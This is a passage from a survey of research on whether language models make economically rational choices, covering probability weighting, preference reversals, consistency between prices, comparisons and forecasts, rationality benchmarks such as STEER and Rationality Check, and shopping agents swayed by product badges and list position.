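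Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested models with 400 invented people, each with an age, a job and a short life story. Asked to label each person's attitude to risk, OLMo 2 7B classed 66% of the men and 4.5% of the women as risk-loving. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 44% and 4%. But when the models priced gambles as these people, the fitted parameters hardly differed between men and women. Llama's exponent for gains was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can't apply a persona to complex decisions.

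The measurement may be the cause instead. In Liu and colleagues' example, the gamble pays $200 with a 30% chance and otherwise $100, and the prompt gives its expected value, $130. The model accepts or rejects seven sure amounts, including the adjacent amounts $125.99 and $141.42. Without probability weighting, anyone with a utility exponent between about 0.45 and 2.4 values the gamble between those two amounts, and so gives identical answers. A fairly cautious woman and a rather reckless man would both fall in that range. Other gambles have gaps in different places, so the full set is more precise, but it would still miss moderate differences.

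The paper's formula gives each prize a separate weight, and these weights need not add up to 1. With a γ of 0.61 and linear utility, an even chance of $101 or $100 would be worth $85, less than its worst outcome. The formula also leaves out the step that turns utility back into dollars. Without that step, an exponent of 0.88 with no weighting would value the $200-or-$100 gamble at $72, which no answer on the list could match, so the fitted exponent has to stay near 1. For OLMo, the exponent for gains was between 1.005 and 1.0052 in every age and gender group. If the researchers used the formula as it appears in the paper, we can learn little about the personas from that uniformity. They fitted a weighting parameter but didn't publish it, and they didn't compare the fit with a rule that uses only the expected value in the prompt.

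### The same pattern without risk

Even a well-identified weighting curve may not describe an attitude to probability. Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one example, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the participant got the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, she got the total from all 100 boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. The mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever the participant's taste for risk.

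Participants in the main experiment made the same errors with lotteries and mirrors. They overpriced the 10% and 25% gains, underpriced the 75% and 90% gains, and did the reverse for losses. On average, the pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who showed it strongly in one tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Using four boxes instead of 100, which made the sums easier, changed little. Among students with five times the stakes, the pattern was weaker in both versions, and 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call probability weighting is a response to complexity.

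The research blog Data Colada published a strong objection. Three-quarters of the participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median price of a mirror was its exact value, while the median lottery price followed prospect theory. In the full sample, 21% priced at least one clearly better option below a worse one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attribute the results to measurement error from a confusing design.

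Careless answers can produce the pattern without any theory of complexity. Suppose someone names the average payoff four times out of five, and otherwise picks a random amount between $0 and $25. Her average price is $4.50 for a 10% chance of $25 and $20.50 for a 90% chance. Dividing these prices by $25 gives apparent weights of 0.18 and 0.82, close to the 0.18 and 0.79 given by Prelec's formula with the values used above.

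Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who improved as they went along. Among those who made no mistakes on the questions, average mirror prices still deviate in the direction prospect theory predicts, as do about 75% of individual pricing errors, and mirror and lottery prices are still correlated. But random answers would produce the same results. A random price for a 10% chance of $25 is too high nine times out of ten, and a person who is careless with mirrors is probably careless with lotteries.

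Simple choices between two options are a better test, because random answers pull the result towards 50:50 and can't create the pattern. The evidence from them conflicts. Data Colada describes a new experiment by George Wu in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but treated the mirrors of both alike. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries. It seems that difficulty and carelessness account for part of the human curve in pricing tasks, and that nobody has settled how large a part.

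None of the four model studies in this section included mirrors, though they would be easy to add. The tester changes only the payment rule and asks in a separate conversation what the model would be paid, to check that it has understood the rule. If a model values a 90% chance of $25 at $19 and the matching mirror at $22.50, its attitude to risk is a good explanation for the lower value it puts on the lottery. If it values both at $19, it is making an arithmetic mistake or falling back on a rule of thumb. Mirrors would be most informative for models that answer without reasoning and for models playing a persona, since GPT-4o already prices ordinary lotteries at their average payout.

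### A description of a chooser

Someone who weights probabilities nonlinearly can still choose consistently. If she always applies Prelec's weights from the opening example to cumulative probabilities, as in the 1992 version of prospect theory, she ranks all gambles transitively and never chooses a dominated one. She does violate the independence axiom, and a tester can check for this directly without fitting a curve.

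A straight curve (γ = 1) does not show that a model chooses well. If a model answers at random, every γ fits its choices equally well once the formula treats them as pure noise. The software will still return a value for γ, which may happen to be 1.

The right curve also depends on whether the model is meant to imitate people or to buy things for them. In both cases, γ is informative only if the tester reports how well the curve predicts choices on new gambles compared with two simpler rules: one that picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, and one that uses curved utility but doesn't weight probabilities. If the curve doesn't predict better than both, the tester has no reason to say that the model weights probabilities.

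## Cross-checks: do beliefs, prices and actions agree?

People often choose one gamble over another and then put the higher price on the one they turned down. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 261 male students to choose between pairs of bets and later to bid for each bet separately. In one of the original pairs, described in Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet has a 97% chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier bet has a 31% chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.85 and $3.93. In pairs like this, students who chose the safer bet often bid more for the riskier one.

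Lichtenstein later interviewed a student who had three times chosen one bet but bid more for another. Lichtenstein and Slovic had offered him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. He chose the safer bet each time and always bid 400 for it, but he bid 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. If he would buy and sell at those prices, a trader could sell him the riskier bet for 500, let him swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 100 fewer points. His choices never contradicted one another, and neither did his bids, so a test that asked only for choices or only for bids would have found nothing wrong.

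Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that bidders start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize matters less. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with controls meant to make the effect disappear, but it persisted. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports the same pattern for delayed payments, where people tend to choose the sooner payment but put a higher value on the later one.

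Careless pricing may account for some of these reversals. In the dollar example, someone who picked a random price between zero and each bet's prize would on average price the riskier bet at $8 and the safer one at $2. Carelessness wouldn't explain the student's answers, which followed the same pattern three times.

### Pricing an item and comparing two offers

Software that shops for people can use a language model to choose a flight in two ways. It can ask the model how much the customer would pay for each flight, then book the one whose fare is furthest below that amount. Or it can show the model two flights with their fares and ask which is better, and by how much. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the two methods agree.

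Suppose flight A takes 6.5 hours and costs $360, and flight B takes 5 hours and costs $450. Without seeing the fares, a model estimates that the traveller would pay at most $400 for A and $460 for B. A is then a $40 bargain and B a $10 one, so B's fare would have to fall by $30 to make the two equally good. In another conversation, the model sees both fares and answers that B could cost $20 more and still be as good as A. The answers are $50 apart, and they favour different flights. This is the cross-format test:

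cross-format gap = stated change in B's price − [(value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A)]

The path test uses only comparisons. Suppose flight M takes 5.75 hours and costs $400. The model answers that M could cost $25 more and still match A, and that B could cost $15 more and still match M. These steps add up to $40, but the model's answer when comparing A and B directly was $20, so the path gap is $20.

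Ford and colleagues ran both tests on six models in July 2026, using flights, apartments and hotels. Each prompt included a short description of the customer, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare. They asked each of 300 questions 15 times, in a fresh conversation each time, and averaged the answers. They also found the single set of item values that best fit all the answers. The dollar columns below show the typical gap (root mean square) between the answers and that best fit, per month for apartments and per night for hotels.

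| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Failed path tests | Failed cross-format tests | Reversals in 48 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 | $38 | $109 | 69% | 85% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 | $48 | $104 | 53% | 77% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 | $52 | $106 | 39% | 83% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 | $74 | $128 | 40% | 65% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 | $142 | $198 | 55% | 88% | 5 |
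| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 | $65 | $247 | 6% | 42% | 1 |

A failure here means a gap too large for sampling error to explain, and a reversal means that the two formats clearly favoured different offers. No model's answers fitted a single utility function. The gaps were modest for flights and apartments, at 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price, and larger for hotels, at 19% to 45%. These figures aren't fairly comparable, because the hotel fit had only three adjustable values for 23 questions, while the flight fit had 19 for 38 questions and could accommodate more of the disagreement. The hotel offers were also odd, since the design combined ratings from half a star to five stars with prices from $100 to $1,000.

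Qwen failed the fewest tests, but its dollar gaps were the largest for hotels and among the largest for flights. Noisy answers make disagreements harder to detect, so ranking models by number of failures can favour the noisiest one. The dollar gaps are more useful, although they are also somewhat noisy.

The cross-format test assumes that utility is linear in money, which means a dollar is worth the same to the customer however much she has already spent. Sensible people can violate this assumption. Suppose a renter can spend at most $2,400 a month. She would pay up to $2,000 for a small apartment and all $2,400 for a large one. The small one costs $1,000 and the large one $1,500, so subtracting each rent from her maximum price makes the small one look $100 better. But with $1,400 left after renting the small one, she would pay $700 more for the extra space, so she prefers the large one at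 only $500 more. The path test needs the same assumption, though usually over smaller sums.

A tight budget could plausibly explain the reversals involving apartments, but it is a less plausible explanation for those involving flights that cost a few hundred dollars. Of the 19 reversals across all six models, 12 involved flights, so most of the disagreement probably comes from the models rather than from tight budgets.

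Ford and colleagues also split four simple changes, such as a longer flight time, into more and more steps. GPT-OSS's average path gap rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16, and Opus's rose from 6% to 17%. Small errors in the same direction, perhaps from rounding, would add up like this. A program that builds a ranking from many small comparisons could go badly wrong even if each answer looks reasonable.

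The study had no human participants, and people would probably fail some of these tests too. It also used one wording for each kind of question. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* that paraphrasing alone greatly changed the prices they inferred from models' hotel choices. A tester who compares formats should use several wordings of each, to avoid mistaking an effect of wording for an effect of format.

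### Do stated probabilities guide decisions?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues compared models' beliefs with their actions. They gave models patient records and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They never told the models how bad a missed diagnosis or a false alarm would be, and they made no assumption about how the models weighed the two errors.

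It may seem that no combination of beliefs and actions could then be inconsistent, but unknown utilities still leave something to test. For each action, let d be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if she is healthy. If p is the probability of illness, then

expected utility of an action = its utility if she is healthy + p × d

As p rises, actions with a high d become more attractive relative to actions with a low d, whatever the utilities are. Noisy choosers don't always take the best action, but the average d of their actions still can't fall as p rises. If it did, the chooser could do better overall, without being any less noisy, by swapping its patterns of choice for the lower and higher p, so that it used the one with the higher average d for the patients more likely to be ill. This argument applies to every random utility model and many other kinds of noisy chooser.

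The tester sorts the patients into five groups by stated probability and has a computer search for any values of d that fit. With two actions, a model would fail if it diagnosed illness in 10% of cases at low probabilities, 60% at medium ones and 10% at high ones. The test is lenient enough to pass a model that diagnosed illness less often as its stated probability rose, because some strange utility function that favours misdiagnosis would fit its choices.

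Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probability reflected all the information the model had used. Suppose a model puts the chance of heart disease at 30% for two groups of patients, yet diagnoses it more often in one group. If people in that group really are ill more often, the model must have responded to something in their records that wasn't reflected in the 30%. If the stated probability reflects everything the model used, also knowing the diagnosis shouldn't help us predict who is ill.

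The study used records on heart disease and diabetes, and simulated cases of fever and crying in children. It tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Only Llama's choices in the fever task clearly moved the wrong way as its stated probability rose. But according to the paper's main statistical test, the stated probability left out some information in all 16 combinations of model and task.

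The omissions were often small. Adding the action reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and 5–6% for the other models, and the improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. Rounding could explain some of the improvement. If a model treats a 31% risk and a 39% risk differently but reports both as 35%, its actions will contain information that its reports lack. A tester could ask for a decimal place and average several reports before concluding that a model acts on beliefs it doesn't state.

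### Contracts with a penalty for failure

A model can also act on its stated beliefs when those beliefs are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for a failure. It could decline any contract, and it estimated its chance of success before deciding. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them.

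Every model's estimates were too high on average, even after repeated failures. Given those estimates, however, the decisions were close to rational. A model usually accepted a contract when its estimate was above some threshold, which could depend on how much money it had made so far. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally good:

threshold × u(money + 1) + (1 − threshold) × u(money − 1) = u(money)

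The tester can use this equation to work out a utility function step by step. Suppose a model with no winnings has a threshold of 60%. If we set u(0) at 0 and u(1) at 1, then u(−1) must be −1.5, so losing a dollar matters one and a half times as much as winning one.

Overconfidence didn't affect all models' profits equally. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits had risen, although its estimates had fallen only a little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

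The evidence that beliefs guide these decisions is weaker than it looks. The models gave the estimate and the decision in one reply, with the estimate first, so a model could make its decision match the number it had just written. The researchers also chose each threshold to fit the decisions as well as possible. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero already predicts 95% of its decisions. And the researchers told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which may explain some of the apparent risk aversion. Asking for the estimate and the decision in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did, would be a better test.

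### How closely choices follow expected utility

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a graded measure for choices with uncertain results. It assumes that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(α × expected utility)

where utility runs from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best. The number α is the measure of sensitivity. At α = 0 the model picks at random. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a model with α = 10 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a model with α = 50 picks it 99% of the time.

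If the tester knows the expected utilities, the choices determine α, because the log odds of choosing one option over another equal α times the difference in their expected utilities. The choices reveal much less about the beliefs and utilities behind that difference. An expected utility of 0.5 could come from an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, or from a guaranteed outcome that the model values at 0.5. Helzner's simulations recover α fairly well but hardly separate beliefs from utilities.

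In Helzner's simulations, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with gambles that had stated probabilities narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%. Such gambles should help more than this, since the tester knows the probabilities and only has to estimate the utilities. Estimates of α improved with more data of any kind, and doubling the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in α by 27%.

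Even α depends on assumptions when the tester must infer the chooser's beliefs. A chooser with vague beliefs and a high α can make the same choices as one with sharp beliefs and a low α, because only the product of α and the utility gap affects the choices. Helzner's statistical model uses prior assumptions about which beliefs are plausible to tell these cases apart. This is a good reason not to compare α across different tests, and Helzner warns against using α to rank rationality in general.

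The measure can still be informative within one test. Helzner had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between insurance claims to investigate and between gambles on urns, at five temperatures each. GPT-4o's α fell as temperature rose in both tasks, and on the urns it went from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Claude showed no clear trend in either task. But the insurance test could reliably detect only trends at least about one and a half times as steep as GPT-4o's, so it doesn't rule out an effect of temperature on Claude.

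A tester could remove much of the ambiguity by asking for the probabilities in a separate conversation and using them in the formula. A low α would then mean that the model's choices didn't follow from its stated beliefs under any utilities the formula allows. The joint test of beliefs and preferences for budget choices could also reduce the ambiguity, since it shows whether any beliefs fit a model's purchases.

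### Forecasts that should fit together

Testers can also check stated beliefs against one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of linked events, one question at a time, and checked the answers against ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another concerns conditional probabilities. If a candidate has a 50% chance of being nominated and a 40% chance of winning once nominated, the chance of both must be 20%.

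Paleka and colleagues scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, as in de Finetti's theorem, but in a market whose prices move as the trader buys. This gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite score about 0.01, whereas 89% and 1% score almost six times as much, though each pair's total is ten points away from 100%. They counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, now long out of date, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 41% of the conditional checks.

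They then compared these scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
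| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check correlated most strongly with accuracy. It is also harder to pass without thinking about the question. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the checks on opposites and rewordings, but fails the conditional one because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Still, these correlations come from a small set of models, and stronger models tend to do better at everything. Scores on a general knowledge exam also correlated with accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38.

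Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing inconsistency improves forecasts. They asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent. The new forecasts were more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or in accuracy. Consistency therefore seems to result from good forecasting in these models rather than cause it, which makes it useful for evaluation but a risky target for training.

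Whether a model passes also depends on how the tester groups the questions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasts. When they asked each question in its own chat, over half of the sets were incoherent for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one chat, the share of incoherent sets fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Grouping may also explain why most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two consistency measures, since both measures compared probabilities for outcomes of a single event.

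Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but don't keep the same beliefs from one conversation to the next. That is a problem for a company whose agents estimate a risk in one conversation and act on it in another.

### What a second question catches

Some fixed rules, such as always splitting the budget evenly between two goods, pass a test that uses one question format but fail when the tester asks a different kind of question. Suppose the goods are two tickets at the same price, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. If a model buys equal numbers of each but puts the chance of rain at 90% in another conversation, its purchases don't reflect its stated belief. Extreme caution could also explain the even split, so the tester should then let the model choose only one ticket. A model that prefers more money and acts on its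 90% estimate would take the rain ticket.

Some disagreement between formats is noise, so the tester first needs to know how much answers vary within each format. If a model's price for a flight varies by $40 from one conversation to the next, a single $30 gap between that price and the one implied by its comparison is weak evidence of inconsistency.

A cross-check can show that two answers conflict, but not which one to trust. With forecasts and diagnoses, the tester can wait for the outcome or look it up, and see whether the stated probability or the action fit it better. A customer's preferences have no such outcome, so the tester has to ask her whether the model's price or its comparison was right.

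## Broad test batteries and agents at work

Each design described so far tests one part of decision-making. Other researchers have combined dozens of tests into a single battery, or given models a job such as shopping and recorded the models' choices.

### STEER's report card

Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, divided economic rationality into 64 skills, or "elements", and grouped them into four settings:

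- Foundations: arithmetic, probability, logic and working out what other people believe.
- Decisions by one chooser: the choice axioms, expected utility and well-known human biases.
- Decisions with other agents: games in which the best move depends on what the others do.
- Decisions on behalf of others: voting and other ways of combining people's preferences.

They wrote instructions and sample questions for 49 of the elements, and GPT-4 Turbo turned these into hundreds of variants for each element, about subjects such as medicine or finance. Every question is multiple choice with one correct answer. In an example about sunk costs, a company has already spent $500,000 on a project. Finishing it would cost another $800,000 and bring in only $700,000, so the correct answer is to stop. Two people checked a tenth of the questions and judged 98.5% of those valid.

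Each question is also graded by difficulty, from simple sums to complicated games. A user creates a "report card" by choosing elements, subjects, grades and a scoring rule, so a hospital could look only at medical decisions made by a single chooser. The card can show a model's worst subject and whether the model fails at simple skills that harder ones depend on.

The published scores are now history. GPT-4 Turbo was the best of 14 models and answered 64% of the questions correctly, but it did no better than guessing on the harder games. The scoring rule is still worth examining. Some elements offer more answer options than others, so Raman and colleagues adjust for guessing:

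normalized accuracy = (share correct − share expected from guessing) ÷ share expected from guessing

They interpret the result as the share of the gap between guessing and a perfect score that the model has closed. This is correct for two options, where 75% correct gives 0.5. With four options, 75% correct gives 2, although the model has closed only two-thirds of the gap. If they used the formula as printed, elements with more options count for more in the average. The choice of scale clearly matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 62% of questions correctly and Llama 2 70B only 42%, but their normalized accuracies were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.29.

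*STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) is a later battery from the same group, with 58 elements about supply and demand. A program fills in the numbers in each question and calculates the answer, so testers can keep producing questions that no model was trained on. Of 27 models, OpenAI's o1-preview was the most accurate on the 13 elements it attempted.

The answer options gave the models a shortcut. In questions about maximizing profit, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put each option into the profit formula and picked the best result. When GPT-4o had to reason before it saw the options, its accuracy fell from 33% to 27%, which is close to guessing. Allowing this shortcut is a flaw in a test of economics, but using it would be sensible for a shopping agent, which also has to choose from a list.

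### Rationality Check

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers six domains and takes most of its tests from research on people.

| Domain | Examples of tests | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Questionnaires on self-reflection and managing emotions | Favourable self-ratings |
| Cognitive science | Logic puzzles, thinking-style questionnaires, bias tasks | Correct answers, analytic self-ratings, less bias |
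| Decision-making | Decision-style questionnaire, ignoring background rates | A "rational" style, less bias |
| Economics | Risk questionnaires, patience, sunk costs | Taking fewer risks, waiting for larger rewards, less bias |
| Game theory | Auctions, prisoner's dilemma, sharing games | Playing the equilibrium strategy |
| Collective rationality | Cooperation games, answering questions as a group | High joint payoffs, correct group answers |

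In the questionnaires, a model rates statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings" on a scale such as 1 to 6. The researchers reverse the ratings of negative statements, average all the ratings and rescale the result from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational). On a six-point scale, an average rating of 5 would become 0.8. For puzzles, the score is the share of correct answers. For biases such as the endowment effect, where people ask more to sell a mug than they would pay for it, a smaller gap gives a higher score.

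Psychologists use such questionnaires because people's self-ratings are related to how they reason. That may not be true of models. Qwen2.5 32B rated itself 1.00 for analytic thinking, compared with 0.60 for people, but it scored only 0.17 on problems that require revising a conclusion when new facts arrive, where people average 0.56.

Larger models generally scored higher. In cognitive science, people averaged 0.58, GPT-4o 0.68, o1 0.77 and DeepSeek-V3 0.79. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, scored 0.75, slightly below V3. In game theory, people averaged 0.72 and only one model did better, while in the cooperation games almost every model beat people. The human figures come from many earlier studies, so each test compares the models with a different group of people.

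To check whether models had memorized the answers, Zhou and colleagues also replaced names and numbers in three famous tests. Most scores hardly changed, but this is only weak evidence against memorization, because the puzzles are still easy to recognize. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the model has to say how long the patch took to cover half the lake. A model that has memorized the step of subtracting one would still answer correctly if 48 were changed to 24.

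### Correct answers and matching answers

Unlike the lily-pad puzzle, the question of whether a traveller should prefer Rome or Oslo has no correct answer, so a tester can only ask it in different ways and check whether the answers match. Both batteries contain questions that appear to test this kind of consistency but have correct answers.

STEER's example for transitivity is one of these. Someone would rather play tennis than run, and would rather run than swim. Would she rather play tennis or swim? A model that understands the rule will answer tennis. But the question supplies the preferences, so it can't show whether the model's own choices are transitive. A model could answer every question of this kind correctly and still make cyclic choices among the freight carriers.

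The names of STEER's elements can also mislead. Its "independence" element concerns added options, so it tests IIA. STEER tests the independence axiom itself under "avoidance of the certainty effect", using a version of Kahneman and Tversky's two questions with prizes of $30 and $45. When GPT-4 Turbo explained its reasoning first, its normalized accuracy on that element rose from 0.08 to 0.51. As with Tak and colleagues' gambles, better arithmetic could explain the gain.

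An answer key can also count a preference as a mistake. STEER has an element called "avoidance of risk-averse behavior", illustrated by a choice between a guaranteed $10,000 and a 50% chance of $25,000. Raman and colleagues assume that every dollar is worth the same, which makes the gamble correct. They say they chose this assumption for simplicity and don't think it is right in every situation. Zhou and colleagues' risk questionnaires instead give higher scores for taking fewer risks. A consistently cautious model would therefore lose points in one battery and gain them in the other.

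Even within Zhou and colleagues' economics domain, caution can raise or lower a model's score. It raises the score on the risk questionnaires. But a model that turns down an equal chance of winning $80 or losing $50 counts as loss-averse, which lowers its score.

Questions with an answer key also detect different failures from questions scored by comparing a model's answers with each other. A model that always picks the first option gets about half the two-option questions right if the correct answers are evenly split between positions, yet its answers never change when a tester rewords a question but keeps the options in the same order. A model with excellent arithmetic and no stable preferences may answer the keyed questions correctly but contradict itself on the others. Adding the two scores together hides both problems because a good result on one kind of question can offset a poor result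 on the other.

### Opposite failures, same average

Suppose a company wants a model to book flights and runs two tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| | Keeps its choice when the order changes | Responds to lower prices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Model Y | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Model X will often overpay on any site the company uses. Model Y's weakness hardly matters on a site that lists the best flights first, but it could be expensive on one that sells the top position to airlines. Taking the lower of the two scores doesn't separate the models, because it is 0.4 for both, and neither does multiplying the scores. Counting the order test twice puts X ahead by 0.8 to 0.6, and counting the price test twice puts Y ahead by the same margin, so the ranking depends entirely on the weights.

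In Zhou and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B both scored 0.68 in cognitive science, but their strengths within it differed. GPT-4o did better at revising conclusions (0.50 against 0.17), while Qwen did better on the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence on events (1.00 against 0.50). These differences would matter to someone choosing between the two models for medical diagnosis.

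The overall score in that domain is a plain average of 17 scales, so a topic's weight depends on how many scales happen to cover it. Four of the scales ask models to describe their own thinking, so self-description makes up almost a quarter of the score. Leaving those four out hardly changes the ranking of the six models with published figures, but adding another three logic puzzles as separate scales would change the weights. STEER's users choose what to count, which suits a buyer with a particular job in mind but also lets a seller publish whichever report card looks best.

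### Shopping for someone else

Shopping experiments can measure how much each feature of a store affects a model's choice. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shop in it. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, so any systematic differences in the models' choices must come from those changes.

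The table shows what happens to a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The price row follows from the published estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rises by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

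Allouah and colleagues also express these effects as price increases. Their statistical model gives each product a utility, and a badge raises that utility by a fixed amount. The price increase that cancels the badge is

exp(effect of the badge ÷ sensitivity to price) − 1

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge has an effect of 1.060 and the price sensitivity is 1.623, so a seller whose product gets the badge could raise its price by 92% without losing sales. Moving a product from the second row of the page to the first offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini.

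Responding to the badge may be reasonable, since a store's recommendation can be a sign of quality. A high position could also be a sign of quality, if the model assumes that stores put their best products first. Allouah and colleagues tested this by telling the models to ignore position, which did little to reduce the effect. Products near the top kept their advantage even when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page. The position effect is therefore an inconsistency, because the order of the same products changes the model's choice even after it is told to ignore position.

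These models are now old, and newer versions may shop differently. Allouah and colleagues found that a model update can sharply change which products sell. They also report that agents have improved at simple shopping tasks with one clearly best choice, but strong position effects remain. In a poster on the same team's later work, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues cover Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position still affected choices, though differently in each model, and badges shifted choices in the same direction as before.

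Rank affects people too. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. The models inspected more listings than people did, and a low position reduced their chance of inspecting a listing by less. But unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

Counting how often a sales message wins can hide how strong it is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two closely matched products, such as headphones, and added a message to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six of the messages won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so they looked about equally strong. But their monetary value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price.

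Some of these messages are informative, since a coffee machine that 10,000 customers chose may well be good. But Buecheler and colleagues also compared "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which are two wordings of the same fact. The positive wording was worth one of the largest premiums, although it won less often at equal prices than a low-stock warning. Paying extra for a product because of that wording is clearly inconsistent.

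A large premium can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices, since any message will then seem valuable. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also report price sensitivity and publish a profile of each model instead of a single ranking. Allouah and colleagues also recommend profiles, because shopping has no single correct product.

### Adding an option to an office task

The experiments by Allouah and Buecheler changed the store's presentation but kept the set of products the same, so they can't show whether an extra option reverses a choice. Routing customer complaints would be a good setting for testing this, because the list of possible actions often differs between companies and changes over time.

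Suppose a customer says that a shop charged her twice. A model can refund her immediately or ask the billing team to investigate, and it chooses the refund. The tester then adds a third action, closing the complaint without a reply. If the model now sends the case to billing, adding the bad option has reversed its choice between the other two. The model may tend to pick the middle action on a scale from lenient to strict. The tester could check by adding an extremely lenient option, such as refunding every purchase the customer has ever made, and seeing whether the model returns to the original refund.

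The extra option must not reveal anything about the case. If "report to the fraud team" appears, a sensible employee might suspect that the shop has had a lot of fraud lately. The tester can prevent this by explaining that the software picks the list of actions at random. None of the studies in this section measured how often such reversals happen in office work.

### Do scores on gambles predict behaviour at work?

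None of these studies tested the same models on both abstract gambles and realistic tasks to see whether results on one predict results on the other. A good score on gambles therefore isn't yet evidence that a model will shop or route complaints consistently.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Zhou and colleagues used a logic puzzle in which the model must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. GPT-4o scored 0.33 when the rule was abstract and 1.00 when it was about something like the legal drinking age. People also did better on the concrete version, scoring 0.44 against 0.19. But o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00 on both, so the gap may be smaller in models that reason first, though the whole test had only six questions.

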